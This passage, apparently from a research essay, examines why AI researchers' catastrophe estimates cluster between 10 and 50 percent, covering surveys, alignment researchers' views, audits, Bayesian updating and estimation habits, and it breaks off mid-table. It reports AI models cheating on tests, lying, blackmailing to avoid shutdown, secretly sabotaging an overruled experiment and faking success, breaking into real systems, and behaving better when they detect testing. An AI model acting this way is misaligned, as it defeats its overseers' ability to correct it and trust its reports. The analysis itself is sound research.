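This is compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent, because a person can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry most about something that is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have felt this way. When they rated eleven possible problems, 86 percent said AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. Grace and colleagues also ranked the problems by extreme concern, and a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe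 came seventh. The London survey also had a response rate of about 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for AI Impacts. AI Impacts made that comparison and has an obvious interest in it, but a low response rate does make it easier for unusual respondents to skew the result.

In a 2025 survey of AI experts by Severin Field, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that most ordinary experts don't dismiss them. Yet only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out, and a single survey can't show which.

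### Support for slowing down

Some surveys cover how fast researchers want AI to be developed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster progress would. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible.

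These questions differ, so the answers don't establish a rising trend. Someone can prefer slower progress without wanting anyone to enforce it, and can oppose maximum speed while being happy with the current pace. The answers also can't be converted into probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent might support a halt because 2 percent of eight billion lives is 160 million, while someone who puts it at 30 percent might oppose a halt because they expect less careful developers to carry on.

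The clearest sign of concern among lab staff is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. It warns of a real risk that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatures show that worry inside the companies extends well beyond a few people who give interviews, but they don't show how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is, since people with estimates of 3 percent and 60 percent could both sign.

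### Whether the labs are different

Lab researchers do seem to differ from academics on whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the frontier-lab researchers were. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

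Someone who expects explosive growth has less reason to think that people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, so this difference could produce higher catastrophe estimates at the labs even if everyone agreed about how hard alignment is. But the evidence is thin. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and spoke to 25, some of whom they found through personal recommendations. Only seven of the 25 were current employees of frontier companies, a category that included Meta and xAI. The study also didn't compare safety researchers at the labs with safety researchers elsewhere.

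Safety researchers' estimates cluster mainly in the survey averages. The medians run from 10 percent in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey to 30 percent in Bensinger's, and the means from 23 to 40 percent. Individual estimates are spread across most of the scale, and many fall outside the 10 to 50 percent range. The averages also aren't independent of one another, because the surveys drew on overlapping organizations and didn't separate respondents' independent impressions from estimates that took other people's views into account. Some of the agreement may therefore be deference.

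The cluster doesn't appear to be unique to the labs. OpenAI's respondents in 2021 had a mean of 21 percent, close to the 23 percent among researchers surveyed by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, who didn't contact OpenAI or DeepMind. The OpenAI median of 26 percent is almost the same as the summit's 25 percent. The most pessimistic group, MIRI, is outside the labs. Estimates differ more between people who work on AI risk and people who don't. However, there are too few survey answers from OpenAI, and none identified as coming from Anthropic or DeepMind, to rule out a moderate difference between the labs and other safety groups.

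Building the technology they fear therefore can't be the whole reason lab researchers give estimates in the tens of percent, because safety researchers who aren't building it give much the same numbers.

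## The case that the range reflects the evidence

People inside and outside the labs may give similar numbers because they are reading the same evidence. Today's AI models do what their developers want often enough to make near-certain catastrophe implausible. But they also misbehave fairly often, and no method of preventing this is known to work on systems much smarter than humans, so a risk of 1 percent looks implausible too. Someone who accepts both points will probably put the risk in the tens of percent.

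The argument predates most of the evidence. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios that Mann was weighing when he put the risk at 10 percent or less. In the optimistic scenario, the safety techniques of 2023 are already largely good enough. In the pessimistic scenario, no technique will ever make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it.

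Anthropic didn't commit to any of the three scenarios, and anyone who takes them all seriously will struggle to reach an extreme estimate. If the pessimistic scenario has a one-in-ten chance, that alone puts the risk close to 10 percent, assuming somebody builds the system anyway. A one-in-ten chance of the optimistic scenario limits the risk to about 90 percent.

Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. It compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. So good behavior in a model that people can still check is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

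### Leike and Hubinger

Two of Anthropic's most senior alignment researchers have published assessments of the evidence that has emerged since then. Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". Many of their views are nearly the same.

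Leike's optimism comes from what happened when companies scaled up reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Some researchers had feared that this would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own, and in early 2025 the signs were bad. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the leading models would blackmail people in simulations to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well". By the end of the year, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all behaving better, and fairly simple fixes accounted for much of the improvement. Anthropic's team added some training examples and prompts aimed at behavior like the blackmail, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward the rate of such behavior in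 its tests was "essentially 0".

He doesn't think this solves alignment for superintelligence. Researchers can still read and understand what their models do, and many current methods depend on that. He still plans to have AI systems help align their successors, so people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Since that model would work at a human level in a field they know well, they could check its work.

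Leike acknowledges an obvious weakness in the plan. Alignment research is one of the "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is difficult to say what a good answer is, and his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising them. A commenter on the essay raised the related problem that many copies of the same model would tend to share blind spots, whereas human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones.

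Hubinger agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned", but he worries because developers have faced only the easy version of the alignment problem. The misaligned models that researchers have caught were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning, and researchers could trigger the bad behavior with invented scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better.

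In early 2024, he had described three ways a model might come to have bad goals, and put odds on each becoming a catastrophic problem. His 2025 essay revisits them:

| How the problem would arise | Odds in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad persona, one of the many characters a model can imitate | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
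| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, rewards seeking power and resources | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have barely encountered it |

Hubinger didn't combine these odds. If the three problems are independent and the odds he didn't revise still hold, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem was 32 to 43 percent with the 2024 odds and is 29 to 39 percent with the revised ones. If the problems overlap heavily, the chance could be closer to 20 or 25 percent. Either way, good news about the smallest of the three dangers barely changes the total. These figures aren't his full estimate of catastrophe, because they leave out misuse, war and failures to supervise smarter systems, but they show how someone can be pleased with today's models and still put the risk in the tens of percent.

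The two men disagree mainly about timing. Hubinger also supports using AI for alignment research, but he thinks making the automated researcher trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems first, and that a race between companies might leave too little time for this. In September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, as saying that researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

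### Audits and simulated sabotage

Leike measures progress mainly by automated audits. One model puts the model under test in a difficult situation and tries to get it to misbehave, and another model judges the result. He calls the method very imperfect but the best available. On Anthropic's audit, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which had done much better than the models released four months before it. The improvement has mostly continued. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as its most aligned model to date on the audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a more powerful model from September, scored slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

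A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, so better average behavior doesn't necessarily make it less dangerous. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company calling the model both the best-aligned it had released and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk.

Simulations from July 2026 give both sides some evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the role of a research agent at an AI company. The agent had objected to a planned experiment, and its manager had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced a file so that the training appeared to succeed while changing nothing, and admitted this only when asked directly. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 acted covertly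 in 1 of 20 runs. The other ten models never acted covertly in a combined 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly.

Ten of the twelve models never secretly sabotaged the work, which an optimist can take as reassuring. But one leading company's model did so more than half the time, and a pessimist can reply that this is exactly the job Leike wants to hand over to AI. I put limited weight on the exact rates because the researchers went looking for situations that would go wrong and developed this one partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Also, 20 clean runs can't show that a model is safe, since they are statistically compatible with a true sabotage rate as high as 16 percent.

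### When learning to cheat spreads

Researchers also cite experiments in which a model learns to cheat on one kind of task and then behaves badly on unrelated ones. Anthropic had reported this in its own models, but outsiders couldn't inspect those models or their training. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, therefore tried to reproduce the effect with four openly available models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The team trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem.

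In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the team planted knowledge of the loopholes by first training the models on about 70,000 invented documents. The two Olmo models then learned to cheat, but the two OpenAI models didn't. On six tests of misaligned behavior, the Olmo models' average rate of misbehavior ranged from 6 to 13 percent across four training runs. Most of the 13 percent came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65 percent.

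So cheating can lead to broader misalignment, but not reliably. Some of the effect may not come from the cheating, because two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the documents, before they could cheat. When the team accidentally combined the two versions, the largest OpenAI model learned to cheat and became less misaligned. The experiment is evidence that misalignment can happen without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will usually produce a dangerous model.

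### Failures that the audits missed

The most serious evidence against relying on audits comes from real incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

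Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30 percent rate is a big improvement, but it is still very high for models that had done well on the audit. Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "very low", and it raised that assessment to "low".

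The incidents also provide some reassuring evidence. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. The models kept to their assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. None seemed to have the kind of secret goal that the most pessimistic theories predict for later systems.

Another reason to discount good results is that models increasingly recognize tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the task measured agents' behavior cut this to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57 and 53 percent. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, so some of the improvement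 looks real, but a tester who saw only the 7 percent rate would badly overestimate it. Peralice tested only one task and calls the work very tentative.

The same problem affects the audits. Anthropic's analysis found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little about how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Leike had a partial answer for an earlier model, Opus 4.5. When his team removed training data that made it suspicious of tests, it became both less suspicious and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only for the testers, it would have become more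 misaligned. Leike's result may not hold for later models, especially since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes can hide misbehavior until some feature of the context triggers it.

### How far the evidence should move an estimate

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much results like these should change their estimates of the risk. Suppose a researcher considers three worlds equally likely: an easy one with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, a middle one with a 25 percent risk and a hard one with an 85 percent risk. Her overall estimate is the average, about 37 percent.

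She then sees some encouraging audit results, which she thinks had an 80 percent chance of appearing in the easy world, 60 percent in the middle world and 40 percent in the hard world, where models might still behave well for now. She multiplies each world's starting probability by the chance of seeing these results there, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100 percent. The table also shows the results if the chances were 80, 20 and 4 percent.

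| World | Risk in that world | Probability at the start | After weak evidence (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | After strong evidence (0.8, 0.2, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 33% | 44% | 77% |
| Middle | 25% | 33% | 33% | 19% |
| Hard | 85% | 33% | 22% | 4% |
| **Overall risk** | | **37%** | **28%** | **9.6%** |

The weak evidence lowers her estimate from 37 to 28 percent. Equally weak evidence in the other direction (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) would raise it to 47 percent. To get below 10 percent, she would need something like the results in the last column, which are twenty times likelier in the easy world than in the hard one and also count against the middle world. If she ruled out the hard world completely but kept 0.8 and 0.6 for the easy and middle worlds, her estimate would still be about 12 percent.

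Several weak results can together provide strong evidence. Five independent results as encouraging as the audit would lower her estimate to about 8 percent. But audits of successive Claude models are far from independent, because if one misses a hidden problem, the next will probably miss it too. A different kind of test that could expose the same problem would provide more evidence than another audit.

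With evidence this weak, the starting point matters more. Someone who begins with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent for the easy, middle and hard worlds has an overall estimate of 15 percent, and the weak evidence lowers it to 10. For someone who begins with 10, 20 and 70 percent, the estimate falls from 65 percent to 56. Both have seen the same results, interpreted them the same way and updated correctly, and they still disagree by 46 percentage points. These inputs are invented, but any evidence that is only about twice as likely in the easy world as in the hard one will leave a gap like this.

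### Whether results carry over to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the evidence is even weaker than this example assumes. Their book separates the time before AI is capable of killing everyone from the time after. Developers can only test their methods before, but the methods have to work after, on a much smarter system and at the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to fix the mistake. Good behavior from today's models is therefore weak evidence about whether that attempt will succeed.

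Some people who have worked at the labs share part of this view. If Anyone Builds It quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, arguing in 2023 that current alignment methods depend on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are.

In the Bayesian example, the objection means that good results today are about as likely in the hard world as in the easy one. If the likelihood of good results is 0.8 in all three worlds, the researcher's estimate stays at 37 percent. The objection doesn't by itself support near-certain doom, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need their other arguments, such as that training gives an AI goals nobody chose and that very few of those goals would leave room for humans. The objection also weakens the case for treating today's misbehavior as proof of disaster later, although failing the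 easy version of a problem is stronger evidence about the hard version than passing it is.

One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* rejected the idea that developers get only one decisive attempt at alignment. The commenter argued that new models are expensive and progress has been smooth, so no model is likely to suddenly become powerful enough to take over, and developers can learn from failures as engineers learn from collapsed bridges. Each aligned model can also help supervise a slightly smarter successor, as in Leike's plan. The commenter cited an experiment in which people with limited expertise, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model. They added that older theories predicted advanced AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly, but today's models behave more like people, which should lower confidence in those theories.

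Hubinger called the step-by-step approach the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance of working. But he thinks it could fail long before any model is able to take over. A misaligned model doing safety research could quietly make its successor loyal to itself, then leave the takeover to a later, smarter model. Gemini's behavior in the simulations is a crude example of this kind of sabotage. He also said Anthropic still relies heavily on people reading transcripts to find problems, so the approach hasn't yet had to work without human review.

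They also disagreed about whether each step will stay small. Hubinger argued that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another commenter replied that this depends on the units, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and two common measures of capability had been rising roughly in a straight line. Hubinger pointed instead to the length of tasks that AI can complete and to AI companies' revenue, though he admitted that measurement is tricky. The chain depends on how hard it is to supervise the next model, which none of these metrics measures.

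The replies do show that today's results are some evidence about future systems. If progress stays gradual, experience with one generation is good evidence about the next, somewhat weaker evidence about the one after that, and much weaker evidence about a system many generations away. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly says that severe hidden misalignment across a current model's behavior is very unlikely, but warns that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

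### Whether the evidence picks out the tens of percent

Anyone who is nearly certain of doom has to explain why models keep getting easier to steer, and has to be very confident that this trend will stop. But developers still struggle to control the systems they can supervise, so anyone who puts the risk close to zero has to explain how they will control systems they can't. Effort may reduce the danger without removing it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and serious investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent.

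A low estimate is easier to defend than this suggests, though, because it doesn't have to depend on alignment being easy. Someone who thinks superintelligence has only a 5 percent chance of arriving this century could share all of Hubinger's worries about it and still put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at a few percent. Advances in AI have made that view harder to hold, but audits and sabotage experiments provide no evidence against it.

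The evidence also doesn't determine a number within the tens of percent. Even Anthropic's formal assessments rate the risk with a word such as "low", not a percentage, and they cover the company's current models, not future superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was low, but described assessments of this kind as ultimately "a function of vibes". A researcher can agree with him about current models and still put the risk over the next ten years at 15 percent or 45, depending on how likely she thought the hard world was before she saw any results. The evidence gives people who start with an estimate in the tens of percent little reason to move outside that range, but it doesn't explain why so many researchers start there.

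## The case that the range reflects how people state deep uncertainty

Researchers may start in the tens of percent because of how people estimate risks they can't calculate. A researcher might average the views they find credible, multiply the probabilities they assign to the steps of an argument, pick a round number or move toward what their colleagues think. Each of these methods can produce an answer between 10 and 50 percent with little evidence about AI.

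### Averaging rival views

Suppose a researcher finds two models of the future credible. In one, developers fix AI's problems as they appear, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. In the other, developers lose control of systems smarter than themselves, and the risk is 70 percent. If she trusts both models equally, the obvious estimate is the average, (2 + 70) / 2 = 36 percent. The researcher in the earlier three-world example started at 37 percent for the same reason.

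She doesn't need to trust the models equally to get a similar estimate. Any weight between about 12 and 70 percent on the pessimistic model gives an average between 10 and 50 percent.

She could also average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 2 percent means odds of 1/49 and 70 percent means odds of 7/3. Averaging the logarithms of two odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

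√(1/49 × 7/3) = √(1/21) ≈ 0.218

Odds of 0.218 correspond to a probability of 0.218 / 1.218, or about 18 percent.

The methods differ most when one model is confidently optimistic. If the optimistic model put the risk at 0.002 percent instead of 2, the simple average would barely move, from 36 to 35 percent, while the log-odds average would drop to 0.7 percent. If exactly one of the models is true and she doesn't know which, the rules of probability give the simple average. Averaging log-odds makes more sense for pooling several people's judgments, since somebody who says 0.002 percent may know something the others don't. Most people who combine models in their heads probably use something like the simple average, so one model with a high risk keeps their estimate high even if the other puts the risk near zero.

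But averaging only produces a number in the tens of percent for someone who already takes a frightening model seriously. If the researcher had only 1 percent trust in the pessimistic model, the average would be under 3 percent. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were estimating the same unprecedented event, and their median for extinction was 0.38 percent. So deep uncertainty doesn't push everyone into the tens of percent, only people who find the case for catastrophe credible but not conclusive, which describes much of the AI safety field.

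### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Another way to get a number is to split the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the possibility that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, before he moved to Anthropic.

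| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
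| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The two steps at 40 percent lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would not seek power under any conditions. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system deceived its testers. The fifth step covers the big gap between $1 trillion in damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, and humanity losing control of its future.

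He treated 5 percent as a rough figure and would have added a point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to over 10 percent.

Five of his six inputs are between 40 and 80 percent, which is where people tend to put things they're unsure about. With six steps, small changes in answers like these make a large difference to the total:

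| Probability given to each of six steps | Total |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

A person who thinks every step toward catastrophe is likely, but isn't sure of any of them, will usually end up with an estimate in the tens of percent. The estimate also depends on how many steps they divide the scenario into. At 80 percent a step, three steps give 51 percent and twelve give 7 percent.

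Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, advises people never to estimate an event's probability by listing the stages it requires and multiplying their probabilities. He gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50 percent, and arrived at about 2 percent. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74 percent.

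Yudkowsky thinks this kind of estimate goes wrong in three ways. People fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier stages had happened, so their probabilities for the later stages are too low. They forget that an outcome can come about by other routes. And they give middling probabilities to whatever someone asks them about, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates about cryonics Yudkowsky had also criticized, replied under the post that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before calling it a fallacy.

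The habit of giving middling probabilities also affects direct estimates. Someone who assigns 60 percent to every uncertain claim will get about 5 percent by multiplying six steps together, but 60 percent by estimating the outcome directly. If Yudkowsky is right about the habit, it could explain both why Carlsmith's original total was low and why people who estimate the risk directly tend to give a higher number.

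Carlsmith tried to test this objection by rewriting the argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This isn't strong evidence, because he already knew the longer version's result and admits he had got used to thinking in six steps. He argues more convincingly that reducing an argument to one question can hide how many things have to go wrong. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* added that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic happens.

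In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger objected to the result itself. A 5 percent risk means 95 percent confidence that there will be no such disaster, which he thought was far too confident for such an uncertain subject. "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism," he wrote. Carlsmith took the worry seriously but replied that it isn't a forceful argument on its own, and that people have to look at the evidence for the disaster in question. He seems right, because the same objection would work against a low estimate for any disaster. Whether an estimate sounds overconfident depends on which outcome someone thinks needs explaining, safety or catastrophe.

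The steps can also be ones that lead to safety instead of catastrophe. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that Carlsmith asked how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how it might reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If reaching that state takes six successes, each with an 80 percent chance, humanity has a 26 percent chance of getting there and a 74 percent chance of never doing so. Six steps toward catastrophe, also at 80 percent each, gave a risk of 26 percent.

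Twelve reviewers gave their own overall estimates, which count against the idea that the method itself produces the range. Only two estimates were between 10 and 50 percent, and seven were below 5 percent. The lowest was 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares. Thorstad's number is so small mainly because he put the third step at 0.1 percent and the fifth at 0.5 percent. He still rejects a central part of the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that nobody has established a strong enough version of the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek power.

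In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, some reviewers also had to say whether multiplying their probabilities for each step gave a different answer from estimating the overall risk directly. Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. So reviewers with firm views either didn't default to middling probabilities or didn't accept the total those probabilities produced.

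### Fifty-fifty and other round numbers

Some people who give a percentage don't mean it as one. In surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many people answer 50 percent. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that the excess of 50s appeared when people supplied their own number and vanished when they were given a scale with explicit response options. They concluded that some people wrote "50" for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, warned that such answers are a problem for anyone who relies on people's stated probabilities.

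A few people who answer 50 percent because they are unsure can change a survey's average a great deal. Suppose 100 people all think a risk is about 5 percent, but 15 of them feel so unsure that they write 50. The mean rises to almost 12 percent, while the median stays at 5. A reader who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that the group put the risk in the tens of percent.

This may be one reason Bensinger's survey, which let people write any number, had a higher mean than Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's, which offered a list of options. But safety researchers are more used to probabilities than most people who answer health surveys, so they may be less likely to write 50 when they mean "don't know".

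The research doesn't directly explain the public figures from the labs, either. None of the twelve entries in the earlier table is a plain 50 percent. The recurring number is 10 percent, which five of the speakers used as one end of a range or as a lower bound. It is probably just a convenient round number, since it is large enough to sound alarming and, unlike 7 or 13 percent, doesn't suggest a calculation that nobody has done.

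An interviewer could learn more by asking people what they mean by the number. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to give their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know.

### Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that he thought the existential threat was more than 50 percent likely, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He settled on 10 to 20 percent after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know". The number that newspapers print is therefore his all-things-considered estimate, which is lower than his independent impression.

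Hinton must have given other people's views a lot of weight. If he reached 20 percent by a simple average, his own 50 percent counted for at most two-fifths of the total, even if everyone he knew put the risk at zero. Averaging log-odds would let him give his view and theirs equal weight if theirs came to between 1 and 6 percent, which is close to the median among machine-learning researchers. He presumably didn't do any such calculation, though.

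Deferring like this is often sensible, since other people may have noticed something he missed, but it makes a group's estimates harder to interpret. Suppose five researchers form independent impressions, then go through two rounds of sharing their numbers and each moving halfway toward the group's average.

| Researcher | Independent impression | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
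| A | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 18% | 24% | 27% |
| D | 38% | 34% | 32% |
| E | 82% | 56% | 43% |
| **Average** | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** |

The five experts' estimates initially range from 2 to 82 percent. After two rounds, they are within 20 percentage points of each other, and all are between 10 and 50 percent. The average hasn't changed, and nobody has learned anything new about AI. A journalist who interviewed the five at this point would report that the experts broadly agree, and couldn't tell how far apart they had started.

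Deference distorts estimates more if people forget that the numbers they hear already include it. A colleague who lowers her estimate because Hinton says 10 to 20 percent may be counting her own opinion twice, since hers could be one of the opinions that led him to lower his.

Deference can't have had much effect on safety researchers' estimates by 2021, when answers to one of Bensinger's questions still ranged from 2 to 96 percent. It more plausibly explains the estimates researchers give publicly, since a researcher speaking to a reporter has more reason than an anonymous respondent to avoid sounding eccentric.

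### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

If these habits produce the numbers, critics who call the numbers meaningless have a point. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's. She adds that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number, which is true if the estimates contain no information. If each contains a little, averaging helps, but much less when people have copied from one another.

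Many of the people who give these numbers agree that the numbers aren't precise. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton was confident only that the chance of AI taking over is very likely above 1 percent and below 99 percent. Carlsmith called his own estimate highly unstable. They disagree with the critics about whether a rough number is better than none.

One reason to give numbers even under deep uncertainty is that words are even vaguer. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the instructions for Carlsmith's reviewers, asked for rough probabilities in preference to terms like "plausible" and "significant risk". *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested how closely 1,202 people's interpretations of probabilities matched a standard scale, and found a closer match when people saw numbers, alone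 or alongside words, than when they saw only words. But this shows that numbers are good at communicating what a speaker believes, which doesn't help if the speaker has no basis for the belief.

Numbers also let other people check a forecaster's record. Fischhoff, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that nobody can tell whether experts know how much they know unless the experts state their confidence explicitly and others compare it with experience. Nobody could make that comparison after human extinction. Carlsmith's approach has an advantage because people can check whether his early steps have happened long before they can check the last ones.

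The best reply to the critics is that decisions require at least a rough number. Suppose a government would pay for a delay in AI development if the risk of catastrophe were above 3 percent. An official who thinks the risk is between 5 and 50 percent can approve the delay without narrowing the range. One who accepts Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 percent can't decide yet, but knows to investigate the low end. An official who refuses to name any number still has to approve or reject the delay, and rejecting it amounts to treating the risk as no higher than 3 percent. As Carlsmith puts it, people's actions often express bets about the future even when they make no forecast.

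A researcher's estimate can help an official choose between two policies only if it depends on how dangerous the technology is. A researcher who would have said 20 percent about almost any frightening and unfamiliar technology hasn't given the official a reason to prefer either policy.

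## The case that the range reflects who takes and keeps these jobs

People who think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe have little reason to spend a career preventing one, and people who think catastrophe is nearly certain may refuse to help a company build the technology. If both groups stay away from lab safety teams, the researchers who remain will mostly give estimates in between.

### A worked example

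Suppose 100 researchers are concerned enough about AI to consider a safety job at a frontier lab. The third column gives the chance that a researcher takes such a job, which requires applying, getting an offer and accepting it.

| Estimate of catastrophe | Researchers | Chance of taking a lab safety job | Expected number at the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
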